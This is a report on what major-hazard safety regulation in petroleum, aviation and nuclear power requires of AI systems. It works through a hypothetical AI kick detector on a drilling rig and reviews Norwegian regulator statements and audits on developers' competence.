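# What AI developers and deployers know about major-hazard risk and regulation

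## What major-hazard industries expect of the people who build and run their systems

Major-hazard industries, such as chemicals, offshore oil and gas, aviation and nuclear power, are those whose ordinary operation could lead to a major accident. Explosions, blowouts, reactor accidents and air crashes are rare, but they can kill many people or do lasting damage. Over decades, mostly after disasters, these industries and their regulators have developed methods for preventing such accidents and rules about who is fit to apply them. Companies are now putting artificial intelligence into these industries' plants and aircraft, and some developers of the most capable AI models publish policies on severe harm their products might cause.

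In autumn 2025, Linn Iren Vestly Bergh told an international conference of offshore safety authorities, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, that many AI developers and leaders "lack familiarity with major hazards and regulatory requirements". Bergh works for Havtil, which regulates Norway's petroleum industry. She did not estimate how many lack this familiarity. Testing her claim first requires knowing what the familiarity would consist of.

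### Why a good everyday record says little

Safety engineers separate personal safety from process safety. Personal safety deals with slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety deals with leaks, overpressure, corrosion and failed alarms, which can lead to fires and explosions. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) built its findings on this distinction. BP had formed the panel after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005. The company had reduced its injury rates and mistaken this for a sign that its process safety was acceptable too.

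Sites with good injury records could still have major accidents. On the day of the explosion, contract workers had just returned from a lunch honouring their injury record, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012). Five years later, company officials flew to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, partly to congratulate the crew on having no lost-time injuries. That same day, the Macondo well blew out beneath the rig and eleven people died.

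Injury rates are a misleading measure of major-accident risk because injuries and major accidents have different causes. A count of twisted ankles does not indicate whether a relief valve works. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, warns that often only chance determines whether a system failure ends as a minor event or a catastrophe.

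Even a record free of major accidents is weak evidence of safety. After *n* years without an event, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is roughly 3/*n*, so twenty clean years at one plant rule out only rates above about 15% a year. Showing from experience alone that the rate is below one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 plant-years without an event. HSE's remedy is to monitor the controls meant to prevent accidents. A leading indicator is a routine check that a critical control still works, and a lagging indicator records that a control has failed, whether or not anybody was hurt. Similarly, a thousand uneventful days in service are good evidence about an AI product's common errors but poor evidence about its rare ones.

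### Safety belongs to the whole system

Checking every part carefully is not enough, because accidents can happen when no part has failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its landing legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody wrote it into the software requirements. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, software and engines all worked as specified. Leveson and Thomas therefore treat safety as an emergent property, which arises from how the parts, including the human operators, interact.

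Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this point to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that high benchmark scores and demonstrations of robustness, which describe a component, are necessary but do not establish safety by themselves. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) similarly criticizes the International AI Safety Report, whose glossary defines the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs.

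The complaint is strongest for industrial uses. A wrong pressure estimate in a refinery may be harmless or fatal, depending on how the operators, alarms and valves respond, so testing the estimate alone cannot show how dangerous an error would be. When a chatbot gives an attacker dangerous instructions, the output accounts for much more of the hazard, so testing outputs is useful, although the harm still depends on who has access and who is monitoring use.

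### Barriers and the level of risk the law accepts

A barrier is a measure that prevents an accident or limits its harm. *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), which Havtil issued under its earlier name, PSA, divides barriers into technical, organisational and operational elements. In drilling, the pressure sensors are technical elements, the driller is an organisational one, and the driller's response to a loss of well control is an operational one. PSA describes how the elements fit together as "who does what with which equipment".

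Barriers must also be independent. Havtil explains in its guidelines that a single fault or incident should not be able to disable several important barriers at once. Suppose that two barriers each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 900, and the second barrier loses most of its benefit. An AI model that both controls a process and raises the alarm about it creates such a shared cause, since one gap in its training data can make both functions fail.

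People count as barriers too, and companies often ask too much of them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) found that the hazard assessments at Macondo relied heavily on prompt and correct action by the crew, but that hydrocarbons flowed for almost an hour without anyone noticing and without the automatic controls closing the well.

AI developers who want to learn the field will find that safety specialists use barriers in practice, but do not all accept the simple theory behind them. HSE's guide depicts each barrier as a slice with holes in it, and an accident as a path through holes that happen to line up. Kroll and colleagues object that this treats failure as random, and argue that an organisation's structure produces it. A budget cut, for example, can open holes in maintenance, training and inspection in the same month.

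No set of barriers removes all risk, so the law must define how much reduction is enough. British law requires duty holders, the organisations legally responsible for controlling a hazard, to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers speak of risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, English courts have interpreted the test to mean that a duty holder must adopt a measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A duty holder cannot defend itself by showing that it is no worse than it was last year or than a competitor.

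Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working when needed, for example a gas detector that must trip a shutdown valve. The main international standard is IEC 61508, one of those Havtil says companies should use for safety systems. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that is rarely needed, SIL 1 allows an average probability of failure on demand between one in 10 and one in 100. Each further level lowers both limits by a factor of ten, so SIL 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

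### Finding the hazards and showing fitness for use

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant design section by section and asks what would happen if there were a deviation such as no flow or too much pressure. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists each component, the ways it can fail and the consequences. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it.

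System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks at control instead. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards that the analysis is about.
2. Model who or what controls what.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, such as a command that comes too late, stops too soon or never comes.
4. Work out the scenarios in which those actions would lead to a loss.

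Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods had found and many more, at lower cost. They promote the method themselves, and some of the comparisons come from workshops at their own university, so the claim needs independent trials. They concede that analysing a system's parts separately still works well enough for older electromechanical equipment.

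Major-hazard industries also expect new equipment to go through technology qualification, which means showing, against criteria set beforehand, that it meets its requirements in the conditions of use. Good performance elsewhere is not enough. Kroll and colleagues recall that Boeing defended a new subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 airliner to regulators by citing its good performance in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not hear about, and fatal crashes followed. A safety case gathers evidence from qualification into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

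### Who must prove what to whom

The methods are widely shared. The legal duty to use them, and the person who checks the result, vary from one industry to another.

| Regime | What someone must show | To whom, and when | Rule on competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals in Europe: the Seveso III Directive, and in Britain the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations | The operator of a higher-risk site shows in a safety report that it has identified its major-accident hazards and taken the necessary measures | The national authority, before operation and at later reviews | The safety management system must cover the roles and training of staff who manage major hazards |
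| Chemicals in the United States: the process safety management standard | The employer carries out hazard analyses and keeps procedures, equipment checks and change controls in order | Federal or state workplace inspectors, who can check afterwards; no prior approval | The hazard analysis team must include someone with experience of the process and someone who knows the method |
| Aviation | The manufacturer shows that an aircraft design meets detailed airworthiness requirements | The aviation authority, before the type enters service | Pilots and maintenance engineers need licences |
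| Nuclear power in Britain | The site licensee justifies safety at each stage of a plant's life | The Office for Nuclear Regulation, before major steps such as construction and operation | Only suitably qualified and experienced people may do work that affects safety |

Aviation law requires designers of large airliners to show that a catastrophic failure condition is extremely improbable, which regulators take to mean about once in a billion flight hours, and that no single failure can cause it. Nuclear regulators give operators more freedom to choose how they argue that a plant is safe, but hold them to those arguments for decades. Verma and Williams (2025) write in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* that running today's reactors safely also depends on long trial and error, shared information, staff accreditation and a safety culture, meaning the habits and priorities that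 decide how an organisation treats risk in practice.

Much British and Norwegian safety law is goal-setting, meaning that it sets the required result and leaves the duty holder to show how to reach it. HSE concludes that the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 therefore already applies to AI, although its drafters never considered the technology. Goal-setting law also requires more knowledge than a rule that prescribes a particular valve, because duty holders cannot reduce a risk so far as is reasonably practicable without knowing what the risk is and what others do about it.

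### Competence as a legal and technical requirement

In major-hazard industries, competence means having the knowledge, skill and experience that a safety task needs, and having evidence to show it. Guidance from Havtil, the Norwegian regulator, defines an organisational barrier element as personnel with defined roles and specific competence, so an untrained operator is a defect in the barrier, much as a stuck valve would be.

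IEC 61508 makes this a requirement for engineers. Under its 2010 edition, everyone with responsibilities during the life of a safety system must have competence suited to their particular duties, and the organisation must document that competence. The standard calls for more rigour as the possible consequences grow and as the design becomes more novel. The factors to weigh include engineering knowledge of the application area, safety engineering knowledge, and knowledge of the legal and regulatory framework, which is close to what Bergh found missing. Even deep skill in machine learning covers only one part of the standard's list.

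The duty extends to company boards as well. *Competent Authority's Messages to Industry*, by Cockton, Walker and Nicholas, sets out what Britain's regulators expect of COMAH sites. During inspections in 2021, HSE found senior leaders with no formal training in major hazards. It had chosen the sites for reasons such as poor performance and high incident rates, so the finding does not describe the average plant. The inspectors want at least one board member to be accountable for process safety. Walker adds that newcomers with net-zero technology need to know the COMAH rules while they are still developing it. He does not mention AI, but the same reasoning applies, because a supplier who learns of the rules only at installation may have to redesign the product.

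British nuclear site licences require the licensee to ensure that only suitably qualified and experienced people perform duties that may affect safety. Neither a degree alone nor years of service in a different kind of plant meets this requirement.

Established companies also fall short of these standards. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found that BP had not effectively defined how much process safety knowledge its executives and refinery managers needed, and had not adequately ensured that its staff and contractors knew enough. PSA's *Barrier memorandum* records that Norwegian petroleum companies differed substantially in their understanding of the barrier rules. Any shortfall among AI developers should be compared with this record.

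### Why a buyer must be able to question its supplier

A plant operator that buys a system from a supplier keeps its legal duty. It has to judge what the supplier tells it, and nuclear regulators call an organisation that can do this an "intelligent customer".

Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Kroll and colleagues warn that accepting a low failure probability on the manufacturer's word gives a false sense of control. The buyer needs to ask what conditions and maintenance the figure depends on, and whether anyone has tested the component as part of the whole system.

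For an AI system, the operator must also find out whether the training data included the rare conditions that precede an accident, and whether the model shares a sensor or a network with a safety barrier. The operator needs control over updates too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that AI models can change without notice, in ways that users can neither anticipate nor verify. A test result from delivery may therefore describe a model the plant no longer runs. Few people may be able to ask these questions well. Verma and Williams note that nobody has properly documented who has skills in both nuclear engineering and AI.

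Two competent firms can also miss a major hazard when they coordinate their safety controls. BP and the rig contractor Transocean had a document to harmonise their controls at Macondo. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the document covered six personal safety topics, such as the height at which workers need fall protection, but did not cover loss of well control.

### Three groups whose competence is at issue

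"AI developers and leaders" can refer to very different groups. Industrial AI suppliers build systems for particular jobs, such as detecting problems in a well or planning maintenance. They need to know the hazards of the plants they supply and the evidence the operators will have to produce. Deployers are the organisations that use these systems in hazardous plants, and they are usually the duty holders. They tend to know their plants' hazards far better than the supplier does, but may know much less about how a learned model fails.

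Frontier model developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, by contrast plan for severe harms that could come from their own product, far from any licensed site, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. COMAH and nuclear site licensing do not cover such a model as a product. Skill in hazard analysis and in reasoning about independent barriers might help its developer a great deal, but knowing those rules would not make the developer competent.

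Evidence about one group therefore does not automatically apply to another. An offshore inspection can show what an operator and its suppliers understand, but not what a frontier laboratory understands. A laboratory's weak safety policy is also poor evidence about an engineering firm with thirty years in process control. The groups overlap when a supplier builds a frontier model into an industrial product, and the supplier and the laboratory may then each assume that the other has done the safety work. Bergh's sentence does not specify whether her "leaders" run AI companies or oil companies.

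## What the rules would ask of one AI system on a drilling rig

To illustrate the missing knowledge, Bergh described in the same conference talk a hypothetical AI model on a drilling rig. The model monitors the well for a kick, an inflow of gas or other fluid, and carries out a series of commands when it detects one. Its developers trained it on too few rare cases, so when a kick produces an unfamiliar combination of readings, the model misinterprets them. Bergh noted that nobody had yet investigated an AI-related incident in the petroleum industry, but she listed automated drilling among the AI uses that companies have started or planned on the Norwegian shelf.

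Drillers pump dense mud down a well, and the mud's weight holds back the fluids in the rock. If the pressure in the rock is higher than the mud's, fluid enters the well, which is called a kick. More mud then comes back than the pumps send down, the mud tanks fill, and the pressure readings shift. The driller has to notice this, stop the pumps and close the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on top of the well. Crews handle small kicks routinely, but at Macondo the crew missed the signs for almost an hour.

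Suppose a supplier builds a model that uses flow, tank level and pressure readings to estimate how likely a kick is, and automatically closes the blowout preventer when that likelihood exceeds a set threshold.

### Which law applies

Norwegian offshore regulations don't mention a system like this, but they are technology-neutral, so they applied to AI even before the regulator, Havtil, wrote about it. On 21 May 2025 Havtil sent operators, rig owners and onshore facilities a letter, *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), which pairs existing regulations with examples of what they mean for AI. Because the letter went to these duty holders, a machine-learning team at a supplier would probably see its contents second-hand, as clauses in a contract.

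A company drilling in British waters would face similar questions. HSE requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, followed by controls that reduce the risks, including cyberattack, so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also regulates the safety of machinery and equipment sold for use at work, so the supplier of an AI product may have to deal with HSE directly.

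How strict the rules are depends on what the model's output connects to. DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, reviewed the subject for the Norwegian regulator in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024). The review distinguishes safety systems, which bring a process to a safe state, from control systems and systems that only advise. Safety systems have to meet demanding standards such as IEC 61508, while advisory systems have few established standards. The same kick model could therefore need very little formal evidence if it only displays a warning on a screen, but a great deal once it can close the blowout preventer. A team that starts with the warning and later adds automatic closure as a software feature has moved the model into another legal and technical category, perhaps without noticing.

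### What the machine-learning team would have to produce

The letter begins with the rule on risk reduction. A company must choose the solutions that give the best results unless their cost is significantly disproportionate to the risk they remove. If it knows too little about a solution's effects, it must choose solutions that reduce the uncertainty. Havtil considers knowledge about AI in safety-related systems so limited that the precautionary principle must apply. The team would need to use the same recorded wells to compare its model with a fixed alarm on the tank level, a physics-based simulation of the well, and a hybrid of physics and learning. If the learned model detects kicks only slightly earlier than the fixed alarm, and nobody can say when it will fail, the alarm seems the better choice under this rule.

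If the model forms part of a barrier, it must meet the same requirements for reliability, availability, integrity, robustness and independence as any other part. The regulator wants requirements that someone can verify, which rules out "high accuracy". A usable requirement might be that the system detects an inflow of one cubic metre within a minute, at any pumping rate, with one flow sensor out of service, and fails on no more than one demand in 100. These figures are illustrative, and the real ones would come from the well design. To write such a requirement, a data scientist needs help from somebody who knows how much gas the well can tolerate.

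To check that the model is independent of other barriers, the team would have to map everything it shares with them, such as sensors, computers, networks and power supplies. Markussen and colleagues point out that a manual override is not an independent barrier if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI. So the driller's button must reach the blowout preventer through separate hardware.

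The model in Bergh's scenario would fail the rule on qualification. Havtil expects companies to set criteria for development, testing and use that represent the real conditions, and to test normal operation as well as failures, hazards and accidents. Companies usually have plenty of data from normal operation and little from accidents. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, is useful for organizing the tests. It separates the inputs the software can accept, those it should expect in operation, those that follow a failure elsewhere, and those an attacker might send. For the kick detector, inputs in operation would reflect pauses to add drill pipe and the heave of a floating rig. A failure might be a blocked flow sensor, or a crew moving mud between tanks without recording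 it in the system. An attacker might falsify the tank level.

DNV-RP-A203, the usual guide to technology qualification in the Norwegian industry, would give the team only limited help. Markussen and colleagues explain that it mainly addresses physical components, and that a company cannot qualify an AI model as a separate module because the requirements apply to the whole system. Some AI systems also give different results when engineers repeat a test with the same input, so the team would have to show that its model gives the same results each time or measure how much they vary.

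The rules require displays to give correct information that is easy to understand. For AI, Havtil interprets this to mean that the interface must show the limitations and uncertainty of the results and let the user act quickly in both normal and critical situations. The team would have to run timed trials with working drillers, whom the company must involve in development anyway. According to Markussen and colleagues, an AI system will not necessarily raise an alarm in a situation outside its training. "No kick detected" could then mean either that the well is fine or that the situation is unlike anything in the training data, so the team needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. Markussen and colleagues also argue that deep insight into the process will in most cases help the operator more than insight into how the AI works. Explanations of the model's reasoning may therefore be less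 useful on a rig than developers expect.

Norwegian maintenance rules cover the model and its data as well as the valves. A company must have a programme that finds and corrects failure modes, and Havtil counts model bias among them. The team would have to specify who calibrates the sensors, what change in the data triggers retraining, and which old tests a new version must pass. IET expects engineers to verify and validate the retrained model and update the safety argument before the system returns to service. This process is far slower than the weekly updates common at many software companies.

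The duty to train people and hold drills applies to anyone who uses an AI system. The supplier could provide simulator exercises in which the model misses a kick, closes the preventer for no reason, or loses its sensors. The rig must also have enough competent people to monitor the well at all times. A manager who justifies buying the system by removing the second person who watches the well from the drilling floor would need another way to meet this rule.

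Finally, the company must keep technical documentation of the system, whether it buys, modifies or builds it. The documentation must cover what data the system contains and how the developers trained, tested and validated it. Havtil must be able to inspect it during audits and investigations. A supplier that treats its training data as a trade secret would make it hard for the rig owner to meet this requirement. A supplier that builds on another company's general-purpose model might do the same, because it may not know what went into that model's training.

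A good machine-learning team already keeps some of this material, such as data records, test results and measures of drift. The barrier requirement, the map of shared parts and the list of accident conditions are less familiar, and the team cannot derive them from the data.

### How many kicks would be enough

A company may want to claim that the detector fails on fewer than one kick in 100. That claim would put the failure rate in the SIL 2 range, 0.001 to 0.01 per demand.

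If the true probability of failure is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, the team needs a series so long that a detector with failure probability *p* would pass it at most one time in 20:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.01 the formula gives 299 trials. A single failure makes the requirement much harder.

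| Failure probability the team wants to rule out | SIL range below it | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | SIL 1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 or more | SIL 2 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 or more | SIL 3 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A rig that took two kicks a year would need about 150 years to supply 299 of them, so the team would have to pool records from many rigs or use a simulator. Simulated kicks are easy to produce and can cover cases that nobody has recorded, but IET warns that synthetic data can only be as representative as the model that generated it. If the simulator leaves out a way that gas can enter a well, 299 simulated successes provide no evidence about how the system would handle it.

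### Why 99% recall is not a SIL claim

Machine-learning teams more often report recall, the share of real cases in a test set that the model finds. A model with 99% recall missed 1% of the kicks in its test set, a rate that appears to fall on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

A small test set leaves the model's miss rate uncertain. If the model missed one kick out of 100, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 4.7%. That bound assumes that future kicks will resemble those in the test. Crews record the kicks they notice, so drilling logs probably overrepresent obvious ones. Suppose that 5% of future kicks are of a kind not in the test set, and that the model misses half of these and 1% of the rest. Its overall miss rate would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3.5%, more than three times the rate in the test.

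Trials must also be independent. A team might cut the recordings of 12 kicks into 300 short segments, test the model on all of them and report no misses. Segments from one kick share the same well, mud and sensors, so the team may have only about 12 independent trials. With 12 successes in a row, the upper bound on the miss rate is 22%, which is too high even for SIL 1.

Recall does not measure false alarms. If the model judges the well once a minute for 30 days and wrongly reports a kick in one judgement out of 1,000, it produces about 43 false alarms in a month that may contain no real kick. Each false closure stops drilling and leaves the pipe standing still in the hole, where it can stick. After forty of these, a crew will want to switch the system off. The team can raise recall by lowering the model's threshold, but this produces more false alarms. IET adds that an AI component may place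 demands on the conventional safety system more often, which gives that system more chances to respond wrongly.

A SIL also applies to the complete function, from the sensor to the valve. If the sensors fail on 0.5% of demands, the model on 1% and the preventer on 1%, the function fails on about 2.5%. Even with a perfect model, it would still fail on about 1.5%.

Even 2,995 flawless and representative trials would not be enough for a SIL, because the standard also requires engineers to control design faults. Engineers can estimate how often parts will fail from wear, but a software fault is present from the first day and causes a failure only when a particular input triggers it. Markussen and colleagues report that no agreed method exists for calculating the probability of such a fault. Safety standards instead set strict rules for how engineers specify, design, write and check all the software,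 including the operating system and the drivers. Engineers who follow the rules may then treat the chance of a software failure as negligible compared with that of a hardware failure. Markussen and colleagues concede that this simplification is open to criticism, but nobody has found a better one.

These rules fit a neural network badly because its developers do not write its behaviour line by line. IET describes a gap between the methods used to produce AI and those the standards recommend. It considers testing alone unlikely to demonstrate even the minimum failure rates, and asks for other arguments as well, for example from analysis. At SIL 1, 29 trials would be enough, but they would have to be 29 kicks drawn at random from future wells, and a team has no obvious way to do that.

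### A conventional layer underneath

Markussen and colleagues do not expect AI to be used in the petroleum industry's safety functions in the near future. The logic of these functions is fairly simple, so the added complexity of AI is hard to justify. In the longer term, they allow that AI might be added as a second way to activate a safety function that only a human can activate today. The kick detector is close to this case.

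There is a real argument for automatic detection, because the standards recommend a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for any barrier that a person has to activate. That assumes the person fails at least once in 10 demands. An automatic detector that failed only once in 100 demands would have a factor of 100, ten times the recommended maximum for a driller. The record of Macondo does not suggest that the driller's limit is too harsh.

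It is hard to show that the "truly" condition is met. In many cases, IET says, an AI component will need a deterministic, rule-based protective layer that keeps it within safe limits. On the rig, this could be a separate set of flow and level sensors with fixed thresholds and simple logic that closes the preventer whatever the model's output. The AI could warn earlier or close the well sooner, but it could not block the simple layer or the driller.

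Suppose the same model also runs the mud pumps, so that its errors can cause a kick as well as hide one. For a control function that nobody has developed to a SIL, the standards require analysts to assume a dangerous undetected fault more often than once in 10 years, however well it has performed. The best case is therefore about once in 10 years. A driller credited with reducing that rate by a factor of 10 would bring it down to once in 100 years, which is hard to defend for a blowout. An independent automatic function that fails once in 100 demands would alone reduce it to once in 1,000 years.

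It is less clear how well a fixed threshold works on a real well. Markussen and colleagues think the argument can be made where measurable values, such as pressure or temperature, are enough to describe the safe limits of the process, but Bergh's kick appears only as a particular combination of values. If simple thresholds caught every kick in time, the rig would have little need for the AI. If they miss some, the protective layer does not cover the cases for which the company bought the AI. The AI may still be worth having as an addition, but the company cannot use it to justify removing anything else, such as a sensor, a test or a person.

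IET doubts that anyone could trust AI enough to let it replace conventional safety systems, though it accepts that AI might improve safety by controlling things that nobody could control before. Neither document tests an AI system. The caution in both comes from how the standards work and how little experience anyone has, so good field evidence or new standards could change it. The international standards bodies published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, in January 2024 and planned to turn it into preliminary requirements in 2026.

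### How aviation and nuclear regulators would treat it

The petroleum industry assumes that control systems will fail from time to time and puts barriers around them. An aircraft in flight often has no safe state to shut down to, so manufacturers develop the critical control function itself to a high level of integrity. Markussen and colleagues call this by far the most demanding strategy and say that few people in Norway have experience with it. An aviation regulator would examine the internal workings of the kick model much more closely than a petroleum regulator would.

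The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described its current approach in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. EASA (2026) sorts AI by its relationship to the human user. A kick detector that only warned the driller would be Level 1, assistance. One that closed the preventer under the driller's supervision would be Level 2, and one that ran with little or no human intervention would be Level 3. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and whether the human's expected role is realistic in an emergency. It says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Authorities should also ask how the operator will detect drift and unexpected behaviour once the system is in service. Most of these questions have a counterpart in the Norwegian letter. EASA examines the learning process in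 more detail because it holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and training that produced it.

Much of this is still a proposal. EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a third version of its guidance for comment, which extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026).

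The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes a more incremental approach. The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, which describes the agency's work on machine learning, says that safety assurance for such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the agency still wants to keep its existing processes where it can. It could do both if applicants went through the familiar approval process with new kinds of evidence. The Air Current explains that the first certification efforts concern "frozen" models, which stop learning once they are in the aircraft. Freezing the kick detector would make its test results easier to rely on, but it would not add the missing rare cases.

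Aviation engineers have tried to work out what the new evidence would look like. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* sets out the safety argument for a neural network that aligns an aircraft with a runway. DAL A is the strictest development assurance level, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. The study covers the foreseeable operating conditions, the training activities, and requirements that address the risk of the network behaving unpredictably. It is a worked example and leaves the question of whether the approach is practical to further research. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

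An industry standard may settle part of this. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from SAE International and EUROCAE, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. The joint committee was formed in 2019, so the standard will have taken about seven years if it meets that target.

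In a nuclear plant, the closest equivalent would be a model that detects a coolant leak and shuts down the reactor. British nuclear inspectors look for two separate kinds of evidence about a computer-based safety system, the quality of its development process and independent checking of the finished product. The checking can include statistical tests like the series of trials above. Showing with 99% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than 0.001 would take about 4,600 trials without a failure. A neural network might well pass the tests, but its developers would struggle to show the quality of the development process, because they cannot trace each part of the network's behaviour back to a written requirement.

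The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects applicants to consider that one software defect could disable every channel of a digital protection system at once, and to show what else would protect the plant. Four copies of the same neural network would all fail because of the same gap in their training data. The licensee would therefore need a different way to shut down the reactor, similar to the simple sensors and fixed thresholds on the rig. IET lists the International Atomic Energy Agency among the bodies still working on guidance for AI in functional safety.

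## What inspectors have found

Bergh's remark about AI developers and leaders was one of four that Havtil's staff made on the subject between June 2025 and February 2026. Havtil has also audited oil companies and rig owners that automate their drilling or control rooms, and some audits led to legal orders. The staff statements are directly about AI developers but name no company. The audits describe what named companies did, but they mostly concern users of the technology, and automated drilling does not always involve machine learning.

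### What Havtil's staff have observed

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who all work for Havtil, wrote *Risk Management and Uncertainty of Artificial Intelligence in a High Hazard Industry*, presented at a safety conference in Stavanger. The paper gives several reasons why companies may struggle to understand the risks of AI, including the speed of development, the possibility of malicious use, and the arrival of experts from new disciplines who are unfamiliar with the potential for major accidents offshore.

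Elisabeth Lootz, a principal engineer at Havtil, gave more detail in *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, an interview based on the conference paper. She said many developers from other industries have limited knowledge of risk management, barrier management, risk assessment tools and the requirements for technology qualification. Some did not understand the setting they were building for, though she did not question their technical skill. On the rig with the kick detector, such a developer might not think to check which sensors the model shares with other barriers.

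Lootz also found too little contact between companies' safety experts and their development teams. Companies often assessed each AI system separately, without considering how several systems would work together across many people and teams. These faults lie with the companies as much as with the newcomers. If an oil company employs people who understand blowouts but leaves them out of the project, hiring better-informed developers would not fix the problem.

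Many companies rely on a person to watch the AI and step in if it fails. Lootz objected that people who only monitor a system tend to lose track of the situation, become less able to intervene over time, and trust automated decisions too much. Bergh made a similar criticism in her autumn talk and added that development projects pay limited attention to human factors and involve few end users or worker representatives. Her remark about unfamiliarity with hazards and rules also covered leaders, which Lootz's did not.

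In *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)*, a presentation to a maintenance seminar on 12 February 2026, Lootz (2026) said that companies do not qualify AI systems or systems with AI elements built in. Her slide has no word such as "often" to limit the claim, which probably does not hold for every system on the Norwegian shelf. She also said that assessments of safety consequences were missing and that plans for maintaining the models were somewhat unclear. She was more cautious about competence than in the interview, saying only that "new" disciplines do not necessarily know the industry and its potential for major accidents.

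These four statements amount to one assessment by a small group of specialists, not four independent findings. Lootz and Bergh wrote the conference paper with Heide and gave the later talks, and the interview repeats much of the paper.

The group has a good view of the industry. *AI requires a holistic perspective*, published by Havtil, quotes Torleif Husebø, its head of process integrity, as saying that the regulator meets frequently with operators, drilling contractors and system suppliers. He shares the concern about competence and says that AI experts alone are not enough to put AI into a drilling system. But he says that most AI in the industry supports decisions and affects safety only indirectly. A developer who doesn't understand barriers does less damage in those uses than in a shutdown system, although Husebø thinks it is only a small step from optimising the drilling process to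 affecting safety directly.

### Automated drilling is a wider category than AI

Lootz, like Bergh, counts automated drilling as an offshore use of AI. Some automated drilling systems use AI, but a system can instead run pumps and hoists with fixed rules or with equations for how mud flows in a well.

The audits centre on Novos, a product from the equipment maker NOV. *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022), from Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (now Havtil), describes Novos as the system that connects several drilling technologies and gives the driller an interface to them. These technologies can include data sent up through the drill pipe, automated calculations and a digital twin, which is a computer model of the well that runs alongside the real one and can control equipment. The inspectors do not mention machine learning.

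Drilltronics, a product from the Norwegian firm Sekal, also appears in several audits. Offshore's *Halliburton, Sekal partner on automated on-bottom drilling system* (2025) describes an installation that combines it with other products in closed-loop control, where measurements from the well feed back into the machinery. Closed-loop control doesn't require a learned model either. World Oil's *Aker BP expands deployment of AI-powered drilling surveillance technology* (2026) describes a clearer case of AI, a computer-vision system that Aker BP is installing on its rigs to spot signs of an unstable well.

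The audits are still relevant to AI because the same rule on technology qualification applies to AI and conventional automation. Criteria are easier to write for a rule-based system because engineers can usually state what it should do in each situation. A company that has not managed to write them for conventional automation will probably find it harder to write them for a learned model.

### Equinor and Novos

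In October 2021 inspectors visited Transocean Enabler, a rig drilling for Equinor. Equinor required the rig's owner, Transocean, to use automated drilling. At the opening meeting, Equinor explained how it had divided responsibility. A supplier developed the technology, a classification society helped test it and assess its internal risk, and Transocean would assess the risk of using it. According to Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021), Equinor had never checked that Transocean's part of this arrangement worked.

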